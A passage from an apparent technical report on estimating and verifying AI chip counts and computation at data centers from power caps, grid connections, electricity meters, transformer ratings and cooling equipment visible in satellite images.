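| Ujeniya and colleagues | H100, H200 | Matrix multiplication | 200–700 W | About 9% lost at 600 W and 17% at 500 W |
| Ujeniya and colleagues | H100 | Streaming data through memory | 200–700 W | No loss, even at 200 W |
| Ujeniya and colleagues | H200 | Streaming data through memory | 200–700 W | Losses at 300 W and below |
| Colangelo and colleagues | H200 | Training and fine-tuning dense models | 200–700 W | Median PFI 1.27 |
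| Colangelo and colleagues | H200 | Pretraining mixture-of-experts models | 200–700 W | Median PFI 1.43 |
| Colangelo and colleagues | H200 | Fine-tuning mixture-of-experts models | 200–700 W | Median PFI 2.10 |
| *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* | 700 W GPU | Generating text, light load | 280–700 W | Less than 2% variation |
| *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* | 700 W GPU | Generating text, large batches and long outputs | 280 W | Up to 44% lost |

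In the light-load case the cap had nothing to do, because the chip was already drawing less than the lowest setting.

### The 100 MW example with capped chips

Capping a GPU's power doesn't reduce the power drawn by the network, storage and other server parts that go with it. Each H100 at the 100 MW site needs 1,452 W of IT power, including 700 W for the chip itself. If the remaining 752 W stays the same, a 500 W cap lowers the total to 1,252 W. The next table uses the matrix-multiplication results for the first two caps and the median PFI for the language models. The PFI rows are approximate because the index averages over mild and severe caps.

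| Cap | Work | Speed per chip | H100s at the site | Total speed in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 100% | 57,400 | 57,400 |
| 600 W | Matrix multiplication | 91% | 61,600 | 56,000 |
| 500 W | Matrix multiplication | 83% | 66,500 | 55,000 |
| 500 W | Dense language models | 77% | 66,500 | 51,600 |
| 500 W | Fine-tuning mixture-of-experts models | 86% | 66,500 | 57,500 |
| 400 W | Dense language models | 66% | 72,300 | 47,900 |

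A 500 W cap makes room for 16% more chips, but the site's total throughput does not rise, and on most work it falls. Capping raises total throughput only when the PFI is greater than the IT power per chip divided by the chip's own power, which for these H100s is 1,452 / 700, or 2.07. Few of the training jobs reached that threshold. It falls to about 1.7 with the server power that Latif and colleagues measured, so a mild cap comes closer to raising total throughput.

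For a strict upper bound on the number of chips, the verifier has to assume the low overheads from the previous section (a PUE of 1.09 and no other IT equipment) and a 200 W cap on each H100. With the measured draw of the rest of the server included, each H100 then needs about 560 W, so the site could run 164,000 of them, nearly three times the best estimate. They would be slow at training, but the streaming test suggests that they might lose little speed on work limited by memory, so the verifier can't dismiss the number as unrealistic.

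Without a power cap, the same low overheads allow 86,500 H100s at the stress-test peak. A 500 W cap would raise the number of chips to about 107,000, but their total speed on matrix multiplication would be only 88,000 H100-equivalents. The maximum number of chips therefore depends heavily on how much the operator is willing to slow them down.

Capping also explains most of how Meta's data center can fit 83,000 GPUs within 150 MW. If nine-tenths of that power goes to computers, as Meta planned for its switchboards, each GPU has about 1,630 W available. At full power, a GPU and its share of the server need about 1,840 W. Limiting the GPU to 80% of its maximum, the level that Ardestani and colleagues found best, saves 240 W and brings the total down to 1,600 W, which leaves about 30 W per GPU for the network and storage.

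The 80% cap can only have been the best choice if those GPUs lose less speed under a mild cap than a PFI of 1.27 implies. This is plausible because the index includes caps as low as 200 W, and Ujeniya and colleagues' first 100 W step on matrix multiplication corresponds to a ratio of about 1.6.

### What Nvidia offered by 2026

Nvidia markets products that exploit the gap between rated and actual power. In March 2026 it announced DSX Max-Q, software that it said would fit 30% more infrastructure into a fixed power supply (SiliconANGLE, 2026). At the end of May it introduced DSX MaxLPS, which raised the figure to as much as 40%, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA launches DSX platform to standardize AI factory infrastructure and grid interaction*.

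Data centers normally reserve enough power for each rack to run at its full rating, but the racks rarely all draw that much at once. Nvidia's software monitors the GPUs and racks and moves unused power to the ones that can use it, while keeping the total within the site's supply. In an example from Nvidia, fixed reservations at a 540 kW site leave 170 kW unused, and reclaiming that power makes room for another rack.

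The 40% figure follows from Nvidia's numbers for its Vera Rubin racks. Nvidia rates each 72-GPU rack at 227 kW. At a PUE of 1.1, a megawatt of facility power leaves 909 kW for IT equipment, just enough for four racks with 288 GPUs. In Nvidia's illustrative inference case for MaxLPS, the same megawatt runs 400 GPUs. Each GPU then has an average of 2.27 kW of IT power, compared with 3.15 kW at the full rating.

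These figures are still mostly unproven. Nvidia was still testing Vera Rubin for the 400-GPU case. The power-management software was a developer preview, and Nvidia warned against using it in production outside authorized collaborations. Nvidia's suggested pilot runs four racks of GB200s or GB300s on the power supply of three, to test whether the four together do more inference than three would. Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA Pushes DSX Deeper Into Data Center Infrastructure* reported that Lancium, a data center developer with 4 GW of capacity under lease, still plans to use MaxLPS.

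For a verifier, the manufacturer's 40% figure is an estimate of how far a count based on rated power can fall short. Running four racks on the power supplied for three would raise the best estimate for the 100 MW site from 39,900 to 53,200 B200s, which is above the 50,000 calculated from low overheads and rated chip power. Combining the low overheads with the extra racks gives about 67,000. The chips would seldom all run at full speed, so multiplying that number by 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip would overstate the site's total computing speed.

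### Hidden computation that a power meter can't exclude

A verifier might also want to check how much work the declared chips did, for example to confirm that a cluster ran only the training its operator reported. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how well a power meter could support this check against an operator trying to mislead it. Summed over a period, their model of a machine's power, $P = rF + P_0$, becomes

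$$E = \bar{r}\,C + E_0,$$

where $E$ is the total energy, $C$ the number of operations, $\bar{r}$ the average energy per operation and $E_0$ the energy of idle draw and other overhead. The verifier knows $E$, but the other three quantities are unknown. A small number of expensive operations can use exactly as much energy as a large number of cheap ones, and no improvement in the meter's accuracy would distinguish them.

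Operations use different amounts of energy because most of the energy goes into switching transistors. Wider number formats involve more transistors, and some data make more of them switch than others. Each switch also uses more energy at a higher voltage. A faster clock doesn't by itself change the energy per operation, because it raises power and operations per second by the same factor, but it usually requires a higher voltage.

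Kimpson and colleagues measured how much the energy per operation varies on an Nvidia A100. They ran matrix multiplications in five number formats, with six kinds of data and two memory arrangements. The energy ranged from 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit arithmetic on demanding data. One joule is therefore enough for between 51 billion and 1.3 trillion operations. The number format alone changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5 and the data by a factor of almost 1.9, while the memory arrangement changed it by only 4%. Ujeniya and colleagues found that the data also affects power draw on newer chips, by up to 100 W.

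Kimpson and colleagues express the result as a ratio, β. It is the largest amount of hidden computation that the meter readings can't rule out, divided by the number of operations the declared machine could do in the whole period at its peak speed. A β of 1 means the readings can't rule out hidden work equal to everything the machine could have done in its declared format. β can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format.

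Two limits determine β. The first comes from energy. Honest work could have used any amount within a range, so the verifier has grounds for suspicion only when the total exceeds the top of that range. The width of the range is the energy that hidden work could use unnoticed:

$$\beta_{\text{energy}} = h\,\frac{r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}}}{r_{\text{hidden}}} + \frac{\Delta E_0}{r_{\text{hidden}}\,C_{\max}}.$$

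Here $h$ is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, $r_{\text{high}}$ and $r_{\text{low}}$ are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, and $r_{\text{hidden}}$ is the lowest energy per hidden operation. $\Delta E_0$ is the uncertainty in the overhead energy, and $C_{\max}$ is the machine's capacity over the period. The second limit is the capacity that the declared work leaves free, $(1-h)\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the speed of the hidden work's format relative to the declared work's format. $\beta$ is the smaller of the two limits.

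For their main result, they assumed that the verifier can confirm that the declared work ran, and that it ran in a 16-bit format. This narrows the energy of a declared operation to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. They estimated that a hidden 8-bit operation adds at least 0.51 picojoules, and 8-bit arithmetic has twice the peak speed of 16-bit. An idle card drew between 63 and 96 W depending on what it had just been doing, so they used an uncertainty of 41 W, which includes an allowance for sensor error. If h is the share of the machine that the declared work takes up, the energy limit is about $2.14h + 0.26$ and the capacity limit is $2(1-h)$. The two limits are equal when h is 42%, where β reaches its worst case of 1.16.

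This bound is cautious because it combines extremes that perhaps no real program reaches all at once. To find out how much of the ambiguity actual programs could produce, the researchers ran pairs of programs on a second A100 that used the same total energy, one with undeclared computation and one without. The undeclared computation reached 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The true worst case for this verifier is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, and even the lower figure leaves a large gap in any accounting based on energy alone.

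More information can narrow the gap. The conditions in the table accumulate from top to bottom.

| Additional condition | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| The verifier confirms that the declared work ran in its declared format | 1.16 |
| The verifier reruns the declared work under the same operating conditions and measures its energy cost | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as in two measured transformer workloads | 0.071 |
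| The chip was in use throughout, which rules out the lowest idle readings | 0.059 |

β falls to 0.34 only if the verifier's hardware uses nearly the same energy per operation as the operator's and the verifier knows the clock speed at which the operator's chips ran. Kimpson and colleagues assumed an energy difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation, based on measurements of additional A100s that agreed to within 2–3%. With a difference of 0.2 picojoules, their example for chips from different vendors, β would be about 0.54. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, rerunning the work leaves β at about 1, and no method for establishing the clock speed independently is ready for use. An antenna near the rack might work, since circuits emit radio waves at the frequency at which they switch.

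To lower β from 0.34 to 0.059, the verifier mainly has to assume that hidden work uses more energy per operation than the minimum measured in the experiments. That minimum came from operations on zeros, which computed nothing useful. Kimpson and colleagues therefore measured part of a real language model, in 8-bit form and processing real text, in two configurations. The more efficient one used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times the earlier minimum. If all hidden work used that much, β would fall to 0.071, and the narrower range of idle power would lower it to 0.059. They don't claim that all useful computation needs this much energy, so 0.059 applies to a particular case and is unsafe as a general bound.

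If the hidden work instead uses a 16-bit format, which is more typical of training a frontier model, the first figure falls from 1.16 to 0.66 and the second from 0.34 to 0.23.

The capacity limit applies only when the hidden work runs on the declared chip. Undeclared chips behind the same meter would have their own capacity, so only the energy limit would apply to them, reduced by the idle power that each extra chip draws. The capacity limit gives β = 0 for a fully busy declared cluster, but this is not evidence against undeclared chips elsewhere in the building.

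The team measured only one GPU model, the A100, on a single computing cluster. The cluster's settings prevented them from controlling the clock speed, so they took the effect of voltage (a factor of about 1.5) from the literature. If the operator can choose the clock speed, β could be higher than 1.16. The team also read energy from the chip's own counter. A real verifier would use an outside meter, whose readings also include power conversion and cooling, and this would make the overhead more uncertain.

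The bound does not yet cover a whole data center, where the operator could divide the declared work among thousands of chips in many ways. How to extend it to that case is an open question. The bound uses only the total energy and ignores how power varies from second to second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, a separate simulation study by the same authors, used the rhythm of that variation to recognize at least 96% of undisguised training runs.

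## Grid connections, substations and electricity meters

The examples so far took a site's power as given, such as 100 MW, and calculated a number of chips from it. The verifier first has to find that power figure. A site on the grid has a contract with its utility, a substation with a rated capacity, and a meter that records peak load and total energy. These can give figures that differ by nearly a factor of three at a single site.

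### What a contract, a substation and a meter can prove

Contracted capacity is the largest load that the utility has agreed to supply. It is good evidence of how much the operator may draw and how much it plans to draw eventually, but not of what it has installed. The limit is commercial rather than physical, and some customers can exceed it with permission. In Alberta, eligible customers can use more than their contracted capacity when the grid has capacity to spare, as long as they accept interruptions (Safari, Hajian and colleagues, 2026, *Guide to AESO Connection Requirements for Transmission-Connected Data Centres*). A verifier who read only the main contract would miss this additional capacity.

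The substation's rating is a physical limit on how much power the site could take if the contract allowed it. The rating changes only when someone adds or replaces equipment, and it doesn't show how much of that capacity the site uses.

The metered peak is the highest load that passed through the meter during a billing period, usually averaged over 15 or 30 minutes. It gives an upper limit on how many chips ran on grid power at the same time in that period. More chips could run the next month, so a verifier needs continuous readings.

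An electricity meter records the total energy a data center uses over a month or year. Dividing that total by the number of hours in the period gives the average load, which sets an upper limit on how many chips could have run continuously.

### MVA, megawatts and transformer cooling

Transformer nameplates give capacity in megavolt-amperes (MVA), not megawatts. In an alternating-current supply, the current can be slightly out of step with the voltage, and part of it then moves energy back and forth without delivering any. Apparent power, in MVA, counts all of the current. Active power, in MW, counts only the power that the site consumes. The ratio between them is the power factor (PF):

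$$P_{\text{MW}} = S_{\text{MVA}} \times \text{PF}.$$

Manufacturers rate transformers in MVA because all of the current heats the windings, whether or not it delivers energy. At a power factor of 0.95, a 100 MVA transformer supplies 95 MW. Modern server power supplies keep the current closely in step with the voltage, so a data center's power factor may be above 0.95. For a strict upper bound, the verifier should assume a power factor of 1.

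A transformer's capacity also depends on how well it sheds heat. The windings sit in oil, which carries their heat to radiators on the outside of the tank. Prolec GE Waukesha's *Thermal Design Considerations* (2024) gives the standard cooling configuration as ONAN/ONAF/ONAF. ONAN ("oil natural, air natural") means that the oil and air circulate without pumps or fans. In the two ONAF ("oil natural, air forced") stages, two groups of fans blow air over the radiators. The nameplate lists a rating for each of the three stages, such as 60/80/100 MVA. In this example, taking 60 MVA as the limit would understate the transformer's capacity by 40%.

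Adding fans to an existing transformer is much cheaper and quicker than installing another one. In a planning example from the US Army Corps of Engineers, fans raise the rating of two 7.5 MVA transformers to 10.5 MVA each. With a 13% allowance for peak loads, the pair can carry 23.7 MVA, and a third unit would bring the total to 35.6 MVA. A verifier should therefore use the rating with all fans running, even if some have not been installed yet.

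A transformer's nameplate rating assumes fairly hot weather, with air that averages up to 30°C over a day and never exceeds 40°C. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern US states, has its member companies calculate more specific limits. PJM's *Guide for Determination of Power Transformer Load Capability Ratings* defines the normal rating as the daily peak load that ages the insulation no faster than keeping the hottest point of the windings at 110°C would. This rating is typically higher than the nameplate rating because manufacturers leave some margin, and it is higher still in winter, when PJM's default air temperature is 10°C instead of 30°C. The nameplate rating is therefore not quite a strict upper bound, even for continuous use.

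### Overloads, weak links and spares

A transformer can carry much more than its normal rating for a short time, because its oil takes hours to heat up. PJM's emergency rating, which covers up to four hours, allows the hottest point of the windings to reach 180°C and the load to reach twice the nameplate rating, as long as no single event uses up more than 5% of the insulation's life. PJM puts that life at 180,000 hours at 110°C, so one emergency could use up 9,000 hours, or slightly more than a year of normal aging. An operator couldn't support a steady AI load this way for long. PJM also warns that other parts of the transformer, such as the terminals and the switch that adjusts the voltage, may not tolerate emergency loads.

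Circuit breakers tolerate less overload. Ardestani and colleagues report that one power panel in Meta's data center may tolerate a 10% overload for 17 minutes but trips within a minute at 40%. A main switchboard may trip within a minute at 15%.

The line, the transformers and the switchgear are in series, so the weakest of them sets the site's limit:

$$P_{\text{site}} = \min(P_{\text{line}},\; P_{\text{transformers}},\; P_{\text{switchgear}}).$$

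Transformers that work side by side add up instead. If a substation has $n$ of them and keeps $s$ as spares,

$$P_{\text{transformers}} = (n - s) \times S \times \text{PF},$$

where $S$ is the rating of each one. This is the firm capacity, the load that the substation can still carry after losing the spares. If the operator is willing to run without spares, $s$ is zero.

For a verifier with incomplete records, missing parallel equipment is therefore the more serious error. Overlooking a weak breaker in series with everything else makes the calculated limit too high but still valid, while overlooking a fourth transformer in parallel with the other three makes the limit too low.

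Transformers often aren't the part of a substation that limits a site's power. PJM's *Large Power Transformers* (2002) requires that a transformer not limit the circuit or station it connects to, so at a substation that follows this rule, the transformer ratings should overstate what the site can draw. Circuit breakers have separate normal, four-hour and load-dump (15-minute) ratings, and PJM's *Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes how to determine them.

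Redundancy can inflate the apparent limit even more. A 2N design has two of every critical piece of equipment. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Data center design considerations* explains that each of the two systems can be large enough for the entire load. Adding up all the nameplate ratings then gives twice the design load.

A substation that the engineering firm Salas O'Brien designed for two data centers has twelve 56 MVA transformers, which total 672 MVA, or 638 MW at a power factor of 0.95. Two 138-kilovolt lines supply the substation. At full load, each line would carry about 1,400 amperes, and if one failed, the other would have to carry 2,800, which is more than most lines at that voltage can handle. The data centers probably use well under 638 MW, because otherwise they would have to shut down part of their load when a line failed, but someone counting transformers in a photograph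 could not tell this.

### A worked example with three transformers

For example, a site with three 100 MVA transformers, one of them a spare, and a power factor of 0.95 has a firm capacity of 2 × 100 × 0.95 = 190 MW. With all three transformers in use, it could take 285 MW. In this example, the operator has contracted for 150 MW, and the highest metered load over the past year was 110 MW.

The site's metered energy depends on its load factor, the ratio of average load to peak load. *Data Center Forecasting* (Blackwell, 2025) gives a load factor of about 90% for the data centers supplied by Dominion Energy, which serves northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market. At that load factor, the example site averages 99 MW and uses about 867,000 MWh a year.

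The table converts each figure to a number of B200s in GB200 racks, once with the typical overheads from the 100 MW example (including a peak PUE of 1.2) and once with the low overheads (a PUE of 1.09 and no IT equipment other than AI servers).

| Figure | Power | B200s, typical overheads | B200s, low overheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substation, all three transformers in use | 285 MW | 114,000 | 143,000 |
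| Substation, one transformer spare | 190 MW | 76,000 | 95,000 |
| Contracted capacity | 150 MW | 60,000 | 75,000 |
| Metered peak | 110 MW | 44,000 | 55,000 |
| Average load, from metered energy | 99 MW | 40,000 | 50,000 |

For an operating site, the metered peak is the most useful of these numbers. It implies that no more than about 55,000 B200s could have run at full rated power on grid electricity at the same time, whatever the substation's size. Limiting each GPU to 960 W, as Meta planned to, would raise the maximum to 63,000.

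The operator could draw another 40 MW, the difference between the metered peak and the contracted capacity, without a new agreement with the utility. That is enough for another 20,000 B200s at the low overheads. Using the rest of the substation's capacity would require a larger contract, and the grid might not have the power. A site still under construction has no meter readings yet, so the verifier can rely only on the contract and the equipment.

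### How much of their requested power large sites use

Connection requests are very poor evidence of load. Developers sometimes file for several locations when they intend to build in only one. ERCOT, which runs the grid in most of Texas, defines a large load as a customer with a peak demand of 75 MW or more at one site (*Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A*, 2025). In June 2026, it was tracking about 474 GW of large loads seeking a connection, around 90% of which was data centers (ERCOT, 2026). As of May 2025, the most the Texas grid had ever supplied at once was 85.5 GW.

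Approvals and contracts are more informative than requests, but sites still use much less power than they have secured. Dominion Energy (2023) compared the eventual capacity of the data centers it had connected since 2013 with their metered demand. In Texas, Gravois (2025), in *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024*, and ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) compared the load that ERCOT had approved with the load it observed.

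| Source | Capacity | Observed load | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion Energy, 2022 | 4,580 MW of new connections | 2,767 MW metered peak | 60% |
| Blackwell, 2024 | 8,115 MW under service agreements | 3,584 MW billed | 44% |
| Gravois, May 2025 | 6,779 MW approved | 4,616 MW, adding each site's own peak | 68% |
| Gravois, May 2025 | 6,779 MW approved | 3,352 MW at the same moment | 49% |
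| ERCOT, March 2026 | 9,042 MW approved | 3,883 MW, adding each site's peak in one month | 43% |

The 60% for Dominion is too high as a measure of what new sites use, because the metered total includes data centers that were already running in 2013. Between 2013 and 2022, metered demand grew by 2,305 MW and connected capacity by 4,513 MW, a ratio of 51%. The fall from 68% to 43% in Texas isn't a real decline in use, because Gravois counted the highest load ever observed at each site, whereas the 2026 figure covers a single month. The approved total had also grown by a third and included sites that weren't operating yet.

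ERCOT has used this experience in its own planning. *2025 RTP Load Update* (Haesler, 2025) reports that data centers due to open between 2022 and 2024 drew 49.8% of the load they had requested. For projects supported only by a letter from a company officer, ERCOT's planners multiplied the requested load by 49.8%, then by 55.4% to account for projects that were late or never appeared, so a 100 MW data center counted as 27.6 MW. They counted projects with signed contracts in full. Even so, the utilities' data for 2026 added up to a peak of 368 GW in 2032, and ERCOT asked the state for permission to replace that number with a more realistic one in *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026).

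*Predicting the Unpredictable*, by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, is the most detailed study and uses meter data from 54 data centers in Texas. On average, a site's highest load to date leveled off at 40–50% of its authorized connection after about two years. The typical daily peak was about 20% of the authorized connection for most of the first three years and rose to 30% after five and a half years.

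These percentages may be too low for AI data centers. The long records necessarily come from older sites, and only six of the 54 were large AI data centers, compared with 28 for ordinary cloud computing and 13 for cryptocurrency mining. A cluster that trains one model on all its chips also tends to peak closer to its capacity than a building with many tenants, because the chips reach their highest power draw at nearly the same time. Any single site can also exceed an average taken over many sites.

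The gap has ordinary causes. Sites fill up gradually. Blackwell gives three to five years for cloud companies, five to seven for colocation companies (which rent out space to other firms' servers), and about one for cryptocurrency miners. Colocation companies also sell capacity, so they want to have it before tenants arrive. Overstating the need has a financial cost, which many customers evidently accept. Utility Dive reports that Dominion's later contract stages guarantee the utility certain payments even if the customer's load falls short.

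### Installing more servers than the supply can run at full power

Data center operators install enough servers to overload the power supply if they all ran at full power, a practice called power oversubscription. In 2007, Fan, Weber and Barroso at Google published measurements of up to 15,000 servers over about six months. Even with well-tuned software, the highest combined power use of groups of thousands of servers was 7–16% below the theoretical peak, and for a whole data center the gap was almost 40%. Google could therefore have installed many more servers on the same supply.

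All the servers could become busy at once, so operators pair oversubscription with power capping. *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026) cites a later Google system that slows less urgent jobs when the load nears the limit, which allowed 9–25% more oversubscription. According to *Lit Silicon* (2025), the practice is now widespread. It works better for AI inference than for training, which uses nearly all the power set aside for it.

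Meta oversubscribes power even for training. One of its 36-GPU racks would need 72.1 kW if every component drew its maximum power. Ardestani and colleagues budgeted only 49.2 kW per rack, because they limited the GPUs to 960 W and didn't expect all the other parts to peak together. They then oversubscribed the data center's IT power by another 8%. By their calculation, the 150 MW site could hold 86,000 GPUs at 960 W or 74,000 at 1,200 W, but limits in the network switches kept the actual number to about 83,000.

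Even this left 5–10% of the capacity unusable because the racks were unevenly spread over the main switchboards, and measurements showed that Meta could raise the GPU limit to 1,020 W. Its engineers also wrote software called Dimmer, which measures the load every second and lowers the power of the GPUs supplied by any switchboard or panel that reaches 97% of its limit. The engineers expect that such software will let them plan for more accelerators in future buildings.

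With oversubscription, an operator may declare chips whose combined rated power exceeds the contracted capacity, and this isn't evidence of a false declaration. Where software holds the load just below a fixed limit, adding chips doesn't raise the metered peak, because each chip gets less power. The meter reading still gives an upper limit on total power, but a verifier has to get the number of chips from delivery records or a count inside the building.

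### Comparing the meter with the declared inventory

The power accounting that Scher and Thiergart described subtracts the expected draw of the declared chips from the measured power. Using the overheads from the earlier formula, the remainder is

$$R = P_{\text{meter}} - \text{PUE} \times k_{\text{IT}} \sum_i n_i\,u_i\,P_{\text{chip},i}\,k_{\text{server},i},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of declared chips of type $i$ and $u_i$ is the average draw of their servers as a share of the rated power. Dividing $R$ by the facility power that one running chip needs converts it to undeclared chips. The PUE here is the actual ratio during the measurement, not the peak PUE.

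Suppose the operator of the example site declares 45,000 B200s, and the meter shows an average of 99 MW over a month. At full rated power, the chips and their share of the other IT equipment would need 94 MW. If they averaged 85% of that and the PUE was 1.2, the site's expected draw would be 95.8 MW. The remaining 3.2 MW could power about 1,500 undeclared B200s at the same average power. But a PUE of 1.24 would explain the difference without any undeclared chips.

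The meter itself contributes very little to this uncertainty. Utilities commonly use meters accurate to 0.2% for customers of this size. The meter can't connect directly to high-voltage wires, so instrument transformers scale down the current and the voltage, typically with an accuracy of 0.3% each. If the three errors are independent, they combine to about 0.5%.

| Source of uncertainty | Assumed range | Effect on the remainder | In B200s |
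|---|---|---|---|
| Meter and instrument transformers | ±0.5% | ±0.5 MW | ±230 |
| PUE | 1.15 to 1.25 | ±4.0 MW | ±1,900 |
| Average draw of the declared servers | 75% to 95% of rated power | ±11.3 MW | ±5,300 |

Uncertainty about how much power the declared chips drew matters over 20 times as much as the meter's error. In the worst case for the verifier, the declared servers averaged 75% of their rated power with a PUE of 1.15, so they would account for only 81 MW. The other 18 MW could run 10,000 undeclared B200s, also at 75% of rated power. At the opposite extreme, the declared chips would have used 112 MW, more than the meter recorded. The same reading is compatible with anything from no undeclared chips to 10,000, and a perfect meter would barely narrow that range.

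Better information about the site would help far more. A separate meter on the IT equipment removes the PUE from the calculation. If that meter read 82.5 MW and the verifier could predict the declared servers' draw to within 5%, about the accuracy Newkirk and colleagues' model achieved on new runs, the maximum number of undeclared B200s would fall from 10,000 to about 3,900. That is still roughly 9,900 H100-equivalents, close to the 10,000 at which Scher and colleagues begin to rate power monitoring as very useful to foreign verifiers.

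An outside verifier without a meter on the IT equipment might learn about a data center's cooling load from how its total load changes with outdoor temperature. Alberta's grid operator defines a temperature sensitivity curve for data centers, which shows the average load at each degree of outdoor temperature. Most of the variation along the curve should come from cooling, so the curve helps narrow the range for the PUE.

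The operator's own readings need checking too. Ardestani and colleagues compared readings from the power supplies in Meta's racks with those from an oscilloscope and from sensors on the power panels, and found that the power supply readings were consistently too high. Meta now uses the 70th percentile of each minute's readings, which closely matches the panel readings, instead of the maximum. If a verifier took uncorrected rack readings as the draw of the declared chips, the remainder would be too small.

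Scher and Thiergart also describe compute accounting, in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips did and shows that the unaccounted-for chip-hours are too few to break the rules. An undeclared chip has no entry in the register but still draws power, so the power comparison is a useful complement, even if it can't detect small numbers of chips. The comparison differs from Kimpson and colleagues' β, which mainly concerns hidden work on the declared chips.

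### Who holds the records and what operators must report

The utility has the contract and the meter readings. The grid operator has the connection request and the technical studies, and whoever owns the substation (sometimes the data center's operator) has the nameplates and test reports. Little of this is public for individual sites. In its published charts, for example, ERCOT merges any category with fewer than five customers to protect customer data.

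In the EU, the Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation under it require data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report to a European database every year. Since 500 kW can power only about 240 B200s, nearly every site of interest to a verifier is above the threshold. The reports include installed IT power, total energy use and IT energy use, so a verifier with access to them can calculate each site's PUE. But the figures are annual and don't include the number of accelerators, and the Commission publishes only national and EU totals.

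US rules focus on connecting new sites to the grid. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their terms for data centers and other large users (Texas RE, *Large Computational Loads*, 2026). Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, wasn't among them, but Texas has gone further. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centers in the connection process. ERCOT then stopped approving data centers and cryptocurrency miners of 75 MW or more to start service, which held up 17 sites that had completed every other step (ERCOT, 2026).

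The audit covers much of what a verifier would want to know about a site before it opens. Depending on the project's stage, developers must attest that they have ordered equipment with long delivery times and signed contracts with builders. They must also disclose similar requests they have made elsewhere, their backup generators and their plans for buying power. ERCOT can inspect sites that are due to connect before April 2027. A parallel review collects information on data centers of 25 MW and up. Both reports are due on December 10, 2026. ERCOT's published list of requirements doesn't mention chips. Of the 290 computer models of new loads that ERCOT had reviewed by August, only about 18% were acceptable on the first attempt.

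China's Energy Conservation Law requires organizations that use the equivalent of 10,000 tonnes of standard coal a year to report their energy use to the government annually. At the official conversion rate for electricity, that threshold equals an average load of about 9 MW, far below that of a large AI data center. The reports and the meter readings stay with the authorities and the state-owned grid companies. A foreign verifier would need an agreement giving it access to them and a way to check that they were genuine.

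## Cooling equipment and heat measurements

Utilities and governments hold most of the electricity records, but much of a data center's cooling equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. An analyst with a good image doesn't need the operator's help to estimate how much heat the site can shed. An inspector on site can do better by measuring the heat directly.

### Chillers, cooling towers and dry coolers

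Most large data centers use chillers to cool the water that takes heat from the server rooms. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) also describes newer designs that leave out the chilled water and pass heat from the racks' coolant directly to the outdoor equipment.

In an air-cooled chiller, a refrigerant evaporates at low pressure and absorbs heat from the water. A compressor then pressurizes the refrigerant until it is hotter than the outdoor air, and fans blow that air across coils to carry off the heat. The compressor lets the chiller supply water colder than the outdoor air, but it uses a lot of electricity. The chiller's capacity falls when the outdoor air is hotter and rises when the site can accept warmer water.

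A cooling tower sprays warm water downward while large fans draw air up through it. Some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest, and the cooled water collects at the bottom. Evaporation can't cool the water below the wet-bulb temperature, the reading on a thermometer wrapped in a wet cloth. In 35°C air, the wet-bulb temperature is about 19°C at 20% relative humidity and 32°C at 80%. The same tower therefore removes much less heat on a humid day.

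A dry cooler has no compressor and evaporates no water. Its fans blow outdoor air across coils filled with warm coolant, so the coolant always stays warmer than the air. Masanet assumes a 5°C difference as a rule of thumb. Racks that accept coolant at 45°C could therefore rely on dry coolers in outdoor air of up to 40°C, which covers most climates for most of the year. Racks that need colder coolant also need a chiller in hot weather.

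| Equipment | What sets its capacity | Water use | Appearance from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chiller | Compressor, coils, fans, air temperature | Almost none after filling | Long box with many small fans |
| Cooling tower | Fans, water flow, wet-bulb temperature | High | Large block with a few wide fans |
| Dry cooler | Coils, fans, air temperature | Almost none, unless it sprays water into the air on hot days | Box with a row or grid of fans |
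| River, lake or sea water | Pumps, water temperature | Large flow, nearly all returned | Usually no fans |

Manufacturers state capacities for particular temperatures, and actual capacity can be much higher in other weather. With the fans and pumps at a fixed speed, the heat that a dry cooler rejects is roughly proportional to a temperature difference:

$$Q \propto T_{\text{coolant}} - T_{\text{air}},$$

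where $T_{\text{coolant}}$ is the temperature of the coolant as it arrives. If it arrives at 55°C, the difference is 15°C in 40°C air and 45°C in 10°C air, so the same unit could reject three times as much heat on the cooler day. A limit calculated for the hottest day of summer doesn't hold in winter.

Engineers also include a margin in cooling capacity. For a data center with 100 MW of IT power, Masanet calculates about 34,000 tons of chilling capacity, including a 20% safety factor. A ton of cooling is about 3.5 kW, so this is about 120 MW. Spare chillers add more capacity, and they look the same as the others in a photograph.

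Some sites store chilled water in tanks, which lowers their peak demand for power. A tank of 10,000 cubic meters whose water warms by 10°C absorbs about 116 MWh of heat, or 29 MW for four hours. The chillers have to cool the water again afterward, so the tank lets the site carry a higher load for a few hours but not around the clock.

### Estimating power from satellite images

Epoch AI used cooling equipment to make many of the power estimates in its database, including the one for Huawei's Horinger campus. Its analysts first identify the type of equipment, then count the units and the fans on each one, and measure the fans' width and the units' floor space. For this they prefer images with a resolution of 30 cm per pixel or finer.

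A statistical model converts these measurements to a cooling capacity per unit. Epoch AI based it on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, with one model for air-cooled chillers and another for cooling towers. The last steps are

$$P_{\text{IT}} = \frac{n \times C_{\text{unit}}}{k_{\text{cool}}}, \qquad P_{\text{facility}} = P_{\text{IT}} \times \text{PUE}_{\text{peak}},$$

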